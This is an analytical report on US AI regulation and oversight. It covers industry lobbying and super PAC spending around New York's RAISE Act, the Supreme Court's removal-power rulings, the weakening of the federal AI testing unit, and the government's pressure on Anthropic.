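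The industry certainly tried to bring about the move, but it is hard to tell whether its efforts were the cause. Industry groups lobbied against the bill in the legislature, failed, and turned to the governor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). One of them, the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025. It sent residents text messages warning that the act would destroy jobs. Hochul raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, an investor who backed the industry's new super PAC. The super PAC ran an advertisement against the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, the same week reporters learned of Hochul's proposal and more than six months before Bores faced any voters. One person who had seen the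 proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

An anonymous source's gut reaction is weak evidence of Hochul's motives, and her spokesperson said that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions. Supporters of the bill had also raised nearly $250,000 for her at an event that Bores co-hosted, and The American Prospect reported suspicions that she was delaying action on the bill to collect donations from both sides. California had passed a law in September, and President Trump was promising an executive order against state AI laws. A governor who wanted a defensible law could have chosen California's text under those conditions without any lobbying.

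Under that explanation, part of the question is who shaped California's SB 53. Companies had lobbied against early versions of the bill, and late amendments cut the fines, relaxed the reporting duty and removed outside audits. Lawmakers who copy the text also copy those concessions. The San Francisco Public Press asked for records that might have shown who requested the changes, but the bill's sponsor did not respond and the legislature declined to release them.

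On balance, the change to the reporting duty looks like weak capture. The public-interest argument for the original wording is strong, the change favoured the companies, and their campaign could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it, either directly in New York or through California. The case for capture is less convincing for the ban, because a fair-minded governor might have made the same choice. Either way, the amended act does more than no act would. It also fits weakening much better than exclusion, because the revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from duties that the largest ones keep.

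### Two networks of super PACs

Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Bores, launched in August 2025. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. The group spends through one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans, a design it took from the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections.

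A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, a nonprofit called Public First Action. The super PACs received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about $2.2 million from five other employees, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page in researcher Molly White's spending tracker.

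Outsiders cannot trace all of this money. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but it does not have to name its donors. Anthropic's gift is public because Anthropic announced it. Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors either. That nonprofit may partly explain why the network's April claim to have raised more than $140 million, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), exceeds the $80.8 million that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* finds in the disclosed accounts of its super PACs.

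AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, by the tracker's count. This total excludes state elections, even though the binding rules for frontier developers in the United States are all state laws. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that mostly support candidates for state office in California, the San Francisco Public Press reports. The federal total may therefore miss much of the spending relevant to existing rules.

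### The Bores primary

The networks together spent more on the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat, in which Bores ran, than on any other contest. The seat is so safely Democratic that the primary largely decides who holds it. Leading the Future attacked Bores and Public First's Democratic committee supported him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

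Published totals for this race differ by millions of dollars, mostly because they count different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts only the two networks, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also includes other committees that favour safety rules.

| Total | Source | Whose spending it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The Leading the Future and Public First networks |
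| More than $23 million | WYSU | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | $8 million from Leading the Future, $19 million from super PACs that favour safety rules |
| More than $29 million | WYSU | AI and technology groups on both sides |
| More than $40 million | Sataua | All outside groups, with or without a link to AI |

Simple addition explains most of the gaps. Every version has Leading the Future spending a little over $8 million. Adding the $13.2 million that Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists for Public First gives Sledge's total, while adding the roughly $15 million that Sataua reports gives the $23 million. The tracker may lack some late filings. Two more committees supported Bores. You Can Push Back, founded by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, and Dream NYC had spent about $0.6 million when the tracker recorded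 it. Adding both amounts to Public First's $15 million gives $18.9 million, close to Rogelberg's $19 million. About $2 million of the broader $29 million remains unexplained. The $40 million presumably includes the $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, contributed in support of Lasher.

So the side that wanted stricter rules outspent its opponents by roughly two to one and lost. But the seat still went to a supporter of AI regulation, which the industry's $8 million did not prevent, so the result was not a victory for Leading the Future. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores, and he told both camps on election night that he would not take his cues from either. Observers had expected him to win anyway. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign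 trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began. Calvin is not neutral, however, and a candidate with $15 million or more of friendly advertising would have risen in the polls regardless.

### What the networks got for their money

The November results were worse for both networks. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Senate race, the most the industry spent on any competitive general election. Their candidate, Republican Darline Graham, lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, 46.7% to 51.1%. Andrews had used the money against Graham, calling her "Data Center Darline". In Florida, Public First spent about $857,000 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by about $260,000 from Leading the Future. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans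 either network backed in close races lost, and that Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

South Carolina was unusual. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, compared with $50.7 million spent on primaries. Leading the Future went on to spend about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had pulled back because the public had turned against AI and its data centres. That is probably part of the reason, but a group that wanted influence over the next Congress might have spent its money in much the same places even if AI were popular. In a safe seat, the winner of the primary normally wins the election, and relatively few people vote in primaries, so each dollar has more effect on who takes the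 seat. Spending on a certain winner in November doesn't change the result, but it may gain the group that member's goodwill.

Win rates are therefore a poor measure of what the money bought. They rise when a network supports incumbents who would have won anyway and fall when it backs riskier candidates, and neither result shows much about policy. The advertisements often avoid the subject of AI. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), Leading the Future's Republican committee spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. The candidate won the nomination. Voters could not learn his views on AI rules from the advertisement, but he knows who paid for it. Michael Beckel of Issue One told WYSU that such spending helps to determine who is involved when legislators write new laws.

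Attacks on one candidate also warn other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to show other politicians what happens to someone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted to show them that such a person would have support. White made a similar point about threats. A threat that works costs little and doesn't appear in campaign filings, because the network never has to attack a legislator who has quietly dropped a bill. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the elections, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

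Deterrence is a convenient explanation because it can make any defeat look like a hidden success, and the studies and reports described here do not measure it. Researchers could measure it by comparing how many AI safety bills legislators sponsored before and after June 2026, separating legislators who faced a difficult primary from those who did not. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act while the advertisements were running. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned openly against AI money and won a seat in the state senate.

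Public opinion limits what either network can achieve, though less than polls about AI's risks suggest. An NBC News survey in March found that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance in a survey by Blue Rose Research. Legislators risk less by disappointing voters on an issue that few people vote on, so a well-organised industry has the most influence on such issues. AI rose in importance faster than any other issue in the Blue Rose survey, and if it keeps rising, the same spending should buy less influence.

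### When a developer pays for stricter rules

Anthropic's support for regulation is also industry influence. The company spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, which it endorsed, and it and its employees fund a network that tries to influence who is elected to Congress. According to the tracker, critics suspect that Anthropic favours policies that would help its business. The suspicion is reasonable, since a law requiring expensive tests would hurt a company that already runs them less than a competitor that does not.

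Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not be spent on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it appears to, because Public First Action also gives to super PACs, and if one donor pays for its educational work, it can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

A rule can benefit a company and still serve the public, so self-interest does not settle whether this is capture. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because legal sellers had to close. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a critic of Anthropic would have to show that the company moved a rule away from the public interest, for instance by adding a requirement that burdens rivals without making anyone safer. SB 53 and the amended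 RAISE Act offer little evidence of this so far, since their revenue thresholds spare small competitors and Anthropic's large rivals can afford to comply.

The two networks are also closer on policy than their advertising suggests. Both accept some safeguards, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, and their main dispute is over whether a federal standard should override state laws. Whichever network prevails, companies or their investors will have paid for much of the argument. Rivalry between the networks is still better than agreement, because each has a reason to expose the other's self-serving proposals, and legislators can learn from that. But the rivalry doesn't help positions that no developer supports. A rule that would be expensive for every frontier developer, such as a mandatory pause after an alarming test, has no obvious sponsor able to spend $25 million.

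### Whether a central regulator would fare better

Ball argues that handing these decisions to a specialist agency would make things worse, because AI developers would not be the only ones lobbying it. AI threatens the income of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and media companies, who are among the most powerful interest groups in the United States. A single regulator with authority over all of AI would give them all a place to apply pressure. Lawyers, for example, could ask it to require that a licensed lawyer review any legal document an AI system produces, which would protect their fees whether or not it protected clients. Ball thinks such conflicts belong in legislatures, where politicians have to face them openly. He proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by competing, government-authorised private bodies in exchange for protection from some lawsuits.

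Ball is right that developers are not the only ones who might capture an AI agency, but the argument depends heavily on how much the agency controls. A lawyer worried about fees or a hospital worried about competition would have little reason to lobby an agency that could only inspect a few frontier developers for catastrophic risks, because it would have nothing to offer them. The case against a general AI regulator is therefore much weaker against a narrow one, and Ball himself wants governance to concentrate on the frontier.

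Legislatures are not obviously safer from special interests than agencies are. Ball concedes that these interests will try to influence AI regulation under any arrangement, and the RAISE Act shows how they can do it without an agency. Elected politicians made every decision on the act, and the most important negotiations took place in private. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule change, accept comments and give reasons that a court can review, but Hochul had to do none of this before proposing to replace the entire bill.

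Competing private overseers would have an incentive to be lenient, because the companies they judge would also be their customers. Credit-rating agencies were in this position before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency, and many of the securities with top ratings later collapsed. Ball anticipates that overseers might compete by lowering their standards and includes safeguards against it, with the government overseeing the private bodies. The government would then need officials who understood frontier models well enough to recognise a lax overseer, and who could withdraw that overseer's authorisation even when a rich developer objected.

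## Loss of independence and staff at oversight agencies

American oversight agencies have lost staff, protection from dismissal and some of their freedom to publish since January 2025. The losses at the Federal Trade Commission are very different from those at the small unit that tests AI models.

An agency that loses staff mainly detects fewer breaches, though one short of lawyers may also drop cases it could have won. Officials who lose protection from dismissal become less willing to act. If the agency can still publish its findings, other enforcers can act on them. In an example with invented numbers, a federal agency acts on 40% of the breaches it finds and publishes the rest, and a state attorney general acts on 30% of those published. Together they act on 58%. If fear of dismissal halves the agency's share to 20%, the combined share falls only to 44%, because the state picks up some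 of the abandoned cases. If the agency also has to keep its findings secret, the combined share falls to 20%.

### The end of protection from dismissal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition law and pursues companies that deceive consumers. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By statute, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

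Slaughter sued and won in the trial court because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court decided the same question against President Roosevelt. The Court reasoned then that the FTC worked mostly like a legislature or a court, so its commissioners did not exercise the president's executive power. That description was hard to defend by 2026, because the FTC now enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies in the government's name. Slaughter did not argue that it lacked executive power. On 29 June the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

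Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who answers to the voters. He argued that officials answer to the president only if the president can fire them. He cited Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people tends to conceal faults because nobody knows whom to blame. The majority also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, arguing that an agency free of the president often becomes more obedient to Congress.

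Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises the dissent's other objections, including that the majority left lower courts to guess how far the ruling reaches. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes Sotomayor as writing that the ruling gave the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown".

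Hamilton's point about blame is somewhat persuasive here, because a president can no longer deny responsibility if the FTC ignores the AI industry. However, voters will rarely hear about cases the agency never opened.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently. Trump had tried in August 2025 to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, citing an allegation of mortgage fraud that she denies. The Court refused, five to four, to let the firing take effect while her lawsuit continues. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) stresses that this was an interim ruling, and that the president may try again after giving Cook notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the Federal Reserve's history, which it traced to the national banks of the early republic. The dissenters in *Slaughter*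 asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should get such an exception. The question is fair because the Federal Reserve also writes rules for banks and fines them, much as the FTC does with other companies.

*Slaughter* largely confirmed a change that had already happened. Trump had by then dismissed dozens of officials from agencies with similar protections, and the Supreme Court had let him keep Slaughter out of office while the case went on. A February 2025 executive order had also required independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review and to follow the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general.

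### What the ruling leaves for an AI regulator

If Congress created a commission to enforce safety rules for frontier models, the president could almost certainly fire its leaders at will. Under the majority's test, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. Writing rules for AI developers, judging cases against them or suing them in federal court would each meet that test.

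A body that only tested models and reported the results might keep its protection from removal by the president, because the Court left open whether offices with no executive power can be protected this way. But a legal right to demand a company's unreleased model might count as executive power, since the body would be carrying out a law against a private party. Without that right, it would need the developer's consent to test the model. In either case, it would have to hand any breach it found to an enforcer the president controls.

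Congress could also adopt procedural rules that make it harder for a president to use the agency. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, which stop an agency from acting with too few members, and supermajority voting. Such rules protect companies from vindictive enforcement better than they protect the public from a lack of enforcement. If a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes for any enforcement action, the president could not turn it against a disfavoured developer without persuading someone from the other party. But the commission would also need four votes to pursue a favoured developer, and the president could block all enforcement by firing the two minority members, since only three would remain.

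Justice Gorsuch's concurring opinion points to another obstacle. He observed that *Slaughter* leaves the agencies' vast powers intact and moves them to the president. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that he urged courts to make more use of other limits. The major questions doctrine, for example, requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. Another limit restricts how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. A statute that told an AI regulator to prevent "unreasonable risk" and left the details to its experts would be open to challenge on both grounds. Congress could answer these objections by writing the details itself, but a test that is sensible when a bill passes may be obsolete a year later.

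The ruling also makes enforcement less stable. DLA Piper advises companies to expect enforcement priorities to shift more between administrations. If a case takes three years and the next presidential election is in two, a developer that expects a friendlier president has a reason to delay the case, even if the current enforcers are determined to pursue it.

### Civil servants and Schedule Policy/Career

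Civil servants do most of the work of finding and preparing the cases that commissioners vote on. Separate laws protect these employees from arbitrary dismissal. On his first day back in office, Trump revived a first-term plan to weaken that protection, renaming it from Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce, issued the final regulation in February 2026. It allows the president to reclassify career jobs that influence policy, so that agencies can fire the people in them without the usual procedures or an outside appeal. The office expected the change to affect about 50,000 positions, roughly 2% of the workforce. The president must approve the positions in a further order before they are reclassified.

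The administration argues that the usual procedures make it too hard to remove people who perform badly or obstruct an elected president's policies. The regulation bars agencies from using it for patronage or loyalty tests. The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump signed the original order, and other unions followed. The unions argue that Congress intended the exception for policy jobs for political appointees, and that an agency cannot relabel career employees' jobs to take away protection they have already earned.

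*Slaughter* may help the government in such disputes. If a court decided that the reclassification broke the civil service statutes, the government could reply that the statutes themselves intrude on the president's power. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language in *Slaughter* was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. The Congressional Research Service also lists those protections among the questions the ruling raises.

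Employees who keep their right to appeal usually take their cases to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which is now weaker. DLA Piper notes that a federal appeals court ruled in December 2025 that the president could fire the board's members without cause, and that the Supreme Court declined on 30 June 2026 to hear a former member's case. Board members may therefore risk losing their own jobs if they reinstate a dismissed inspector.

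How much this affects AI oversight depends on which jobs count as influencing policy. A scientist who tests models might well not count, but a manager who decides whether an alarming result becomes a formal warning easily could. The manager's decision matters more for enforcement.

### What the FTC has done since 2025

The FTC has no frontier safety rules to enforce, but it has general authority to act against deception. If a developer published a safety framework and then ignored it, the FTC could argue that the company had misled its customers. The agency's record on AI therefore gives some idea of how much federal enforcement remains after an agency loses its independence.

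In September 2024, under President Biden, the FTC announced five cases against companies that it accused of using or selling AI deceptively. It brought at least three more AI deception cases in 2025, after its leadership changed. Two were against Click Profit and Air AI, which it accused of selling business opportunities with false promises about earnings. Another was against Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate, while the FTC put its accuracy on general text at 53%. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they check whether companion chatbots harm children. That month Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims about how it signed up and kept Prime subscribers.

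In December 2025 the FTC also cancelled its order against Rytr, one of the five companies from 2024. The order had required Rytr to stop offering a service in its writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. Five months before the cancellation, the administration had told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Presidential control is an obvious explanation, but Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair at the time, had voted against the Rytr case as a commissioner in 2024 and quite possibly would have wanted to cancel the order without any instruction.

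The FTC brought five AI deception cases before the change and at least three in the year after it. Although it also cancelled one order, by these counts it did not abandon the subject. The numbers are too small to establish a trend, and they leave out any investigations the agency closed quietly. They are also weak evidence about frontier safety, since none of the eight cases concerned a frontier developer's safety promises. Meanwhile, the agency was shrinking. Ferguson told Congress in 2025 that it had begun the fiscal year with about 1,315 employees and planned to end it with about 1,100, a cut of 16%. Cases against small companies with implausible advertisements take relatively few resources, so an agency short of staff can keep bringing them long after it has lost the capacity to take on a company like Google.

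### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The federal unit that tests frontier models has never been legally independent. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. It could not compel developers to do anything, and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

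In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick asking whether someone had checked that a model was safe, and adding, "we're not going to regulate it". CAISI's new mission included protecting American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an unusual task for a safety tester. But MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the same core mission under a new name. CAISI continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

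By October 2026 the name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The mission on NIST's CAISSI page still consists of voluntary agreements, tests for dangers to national security, and the foreign regulation clause.

Changes of leadership damaged the unit more than changes of name. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The removal came two months before *Slaughter*, which shows that the ruling mattered little for a unit like this. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head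 of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason for the departure. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had pushed out both men, and asked why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since been acting head of the unit alongside his main job.

### What the unit stopped publishing

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI, the government's AI-testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The 2 June order moved much of the work into secrecy. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, explains that the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency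 (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's involvement but argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

The pause in publishing was narrower than some accounts suggest. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. But NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and later that month the unit published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), about another Chinese model. In October it and the two security agencies issued *Key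 Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents act without authorisation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) then invited comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI increases a person's ability to carry out a task.

The public can therefore still read the unit's advice to developers and some of its findings about Chinese models. The gap in findings about American models is more serious because American safety rules mostly cover those models. According to Khanna's letter, even the assessments of Chinese models no longer cover censorship and propaganda, although the administration had told the unit to study both in its own AI Action Plan.

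Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help someone repeat the attack. That risk is a much stronger reason to withhold the method than the test result. A short notice that a model had failed a test, without technical details, would help a state attorney general decide whether to ask the developer for its records.

### Reporting to the White House

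Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the unit's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the unit six months earlier. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the unit's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

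The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the unit's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that the White House could now alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others told the AP that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and money.

The defenders have a point, because the unit did not have much influence when it was further from the White House. Transformer describes it as peripheral to the administration's decisions in June to block Anthropic's most advanced models and to delay one of OpenAI's, although it appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days beforehand. Those decisions might have had a better technical basis if the people who ran the tests had taken part in them. None of these reports identifies a case of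 the White House changing the unit's findings.

The informality is more troubling than the reporting line. If the transfer were formal, Congress could ask who had given an instruction and on what authority, but an informal request to soften or delay a result might leave no evidence for an investigator to find. The unit also depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, so it now has reason to avoid upsetting the companies it tests as well as the president's advisers.

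### Money and staff compared with Britain

The best comparison for the unit is Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests frontier models and lacks direct regulatory powers. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American unit's funding and more than three times its staff, while the AP story puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. The AP's ratio is higher mainly because it counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan that the unit received from a government technology fund and is spending over two years. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

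| Body or proposal | Yearly funding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US unit, money from Congress only | $10 million | ABC News |
| US unit, including this year's share of the loan | About $15 million | Transformer |
| US unit under the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | $20 million | Transformer |
| US unit under the draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Transformer |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million to $90 million | Calculated from the two ratios |

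The think tank IFP estimates that the unit would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it, which is close to what Britain already spends.

The British institute's larger budget seems to help it find more vulnerabilities. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several, and the American unit with none, in the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because developers choose what goes into these documents and the American unit may have reported weaknesses through classified channels. The American unit is small but has talented researchers, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But a small team can test only a limited number of models, and losing any one researcher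 matters more than it would at the British institute.

More money would not give the unit any power over developers. The House bill would write the unit's existing functions into law, making the unit harder for an administration to abolish. The draft Great American AI Act would go further and have the unit license the private bodies that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Licensing is also close to the kind of power that *Slaughter* puts under the president's control, so the unit would probably gain power but not independence.

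### Do insulated agencies perform better?

Research on other agencies gives some support to the idea that insulation from politics improves performance. David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) used the George W. Bush administration's own performance grades for federal programmes, and found that programmes under politically appointed bureau chiefs received lower management grades than those under career officials. The appointees had more education and more varied experience, but neither was related to performance. Career officials had served longer and knew their bureaus better, and both of these were related to better performance. On that evidence, a testing unit that went through two heads in four months lost valuable experience and knowledge of the unit, however good the two men were.

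Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. But Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation once they accounted for other differences between countries. A country that dislikes inflation may be more likely both to create an independent bank and to support its decisions. Similarly, a country that takes AI safety seriously could be more likely both to create an independent oversight agency and to support its decisions.

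Protected staff can, however, perform worse under a president whose politics they do not share, as supporters of Schedule Policy/Career would expect. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) followed US federal procurement officers through changes of president. When an officer's politics did not match the president's, cost overruns on the officer's contracts were about 8% above the average overrun. The researchers attribute this to lower morale. But the study does not show that agencies would do better by firing these officers, since replacements would have less experience and their politics would stop matching at the next change of party.

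Legal independence also protected the FTC less than its defenders sometimes imply. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran found that the agency's choice of cases followed the preferences of the senators who oversaw it. When those senators became less interested in aggressive consumer protection in the late 1970s, the FTC retreated. This supports the *Slaughter* majority's suspicion that independence from the president often means dependence on Congress. But a company will find it harder to get a case dropped if it has to win over a committee of senators as well as the president.

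None of these studies concerns a regulator of frontier AI, and most performance measures do not capture whether an agency confronts a powerful company. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman, 2006) comes closer. It examined what former telephone monopolies in Europe could charge rivals to connect to their networks. The charges tended to be higher, to the former monopoly's benefit, where the government owned more of it, but independent regulators reduced that effect. Independence was therefore especially useful where the government had a financial interest in the company it regulated, which is a reason to look closely at what the American government wants from its AI developers.

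## Government leverage over AI developers

The US government can pressure a frontier developer even without an AI safety rule, because it already controls several things the developer needs. It buys AI systems, decides which technology may go to foreigners, and can delay or challenge large mergers. Congress gave officials wide discretion over these matters, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

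Contracts are the mildest form of pressure. Officials can generally buy from whichever company they prefer, so a developer that loses a contract has little recourse, but it may not lose much money. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning almost $200 million a day.

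A procurement ban also affects other companies that sell to the government, which increases the harm to the developer. A contractor whose product runs on Anthropic's Claude models has to replace them or give up the government work. Two statutes let the Defense Department exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". When the department used them against Anthropic, Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one earlier publicly reported use.

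Export controls let the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. The department can also treat sharing that technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A ban on foreign users effectively bans any online service that cannot tell which of its users are foreign.

Companies planning a large acquisition must notify the Justice Department and the FTC and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents, or sue to stop the deal. Broadcasters also need approval from their own regulator. A long investigation can end a deal that a court would have allowed, because sellers and lenders may not wait.

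These powers can cost a company far more than a fine, but they do little to improve safety if officials use them for reasons other than safety. Suppose an order would cost a developer $350 million, roughly what Anthropic would lose if the government blocked a tenth of its sales for 19 days. Whatever its test results, the developer expects a 10% chance of such an order if it stays on good terms with the government and a 50% chance if it criticises the government. (Both percentages are invented.) Criticism then adds $140 million to its expected losses, but hiding a dangerous test result adds nothing. If officials might also respond to an honest report by blocking the model, the company has a reason to hide the result.

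### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance while these terms applied. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

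On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The designation would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though invoking the Act would imply that it was too important to do without. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

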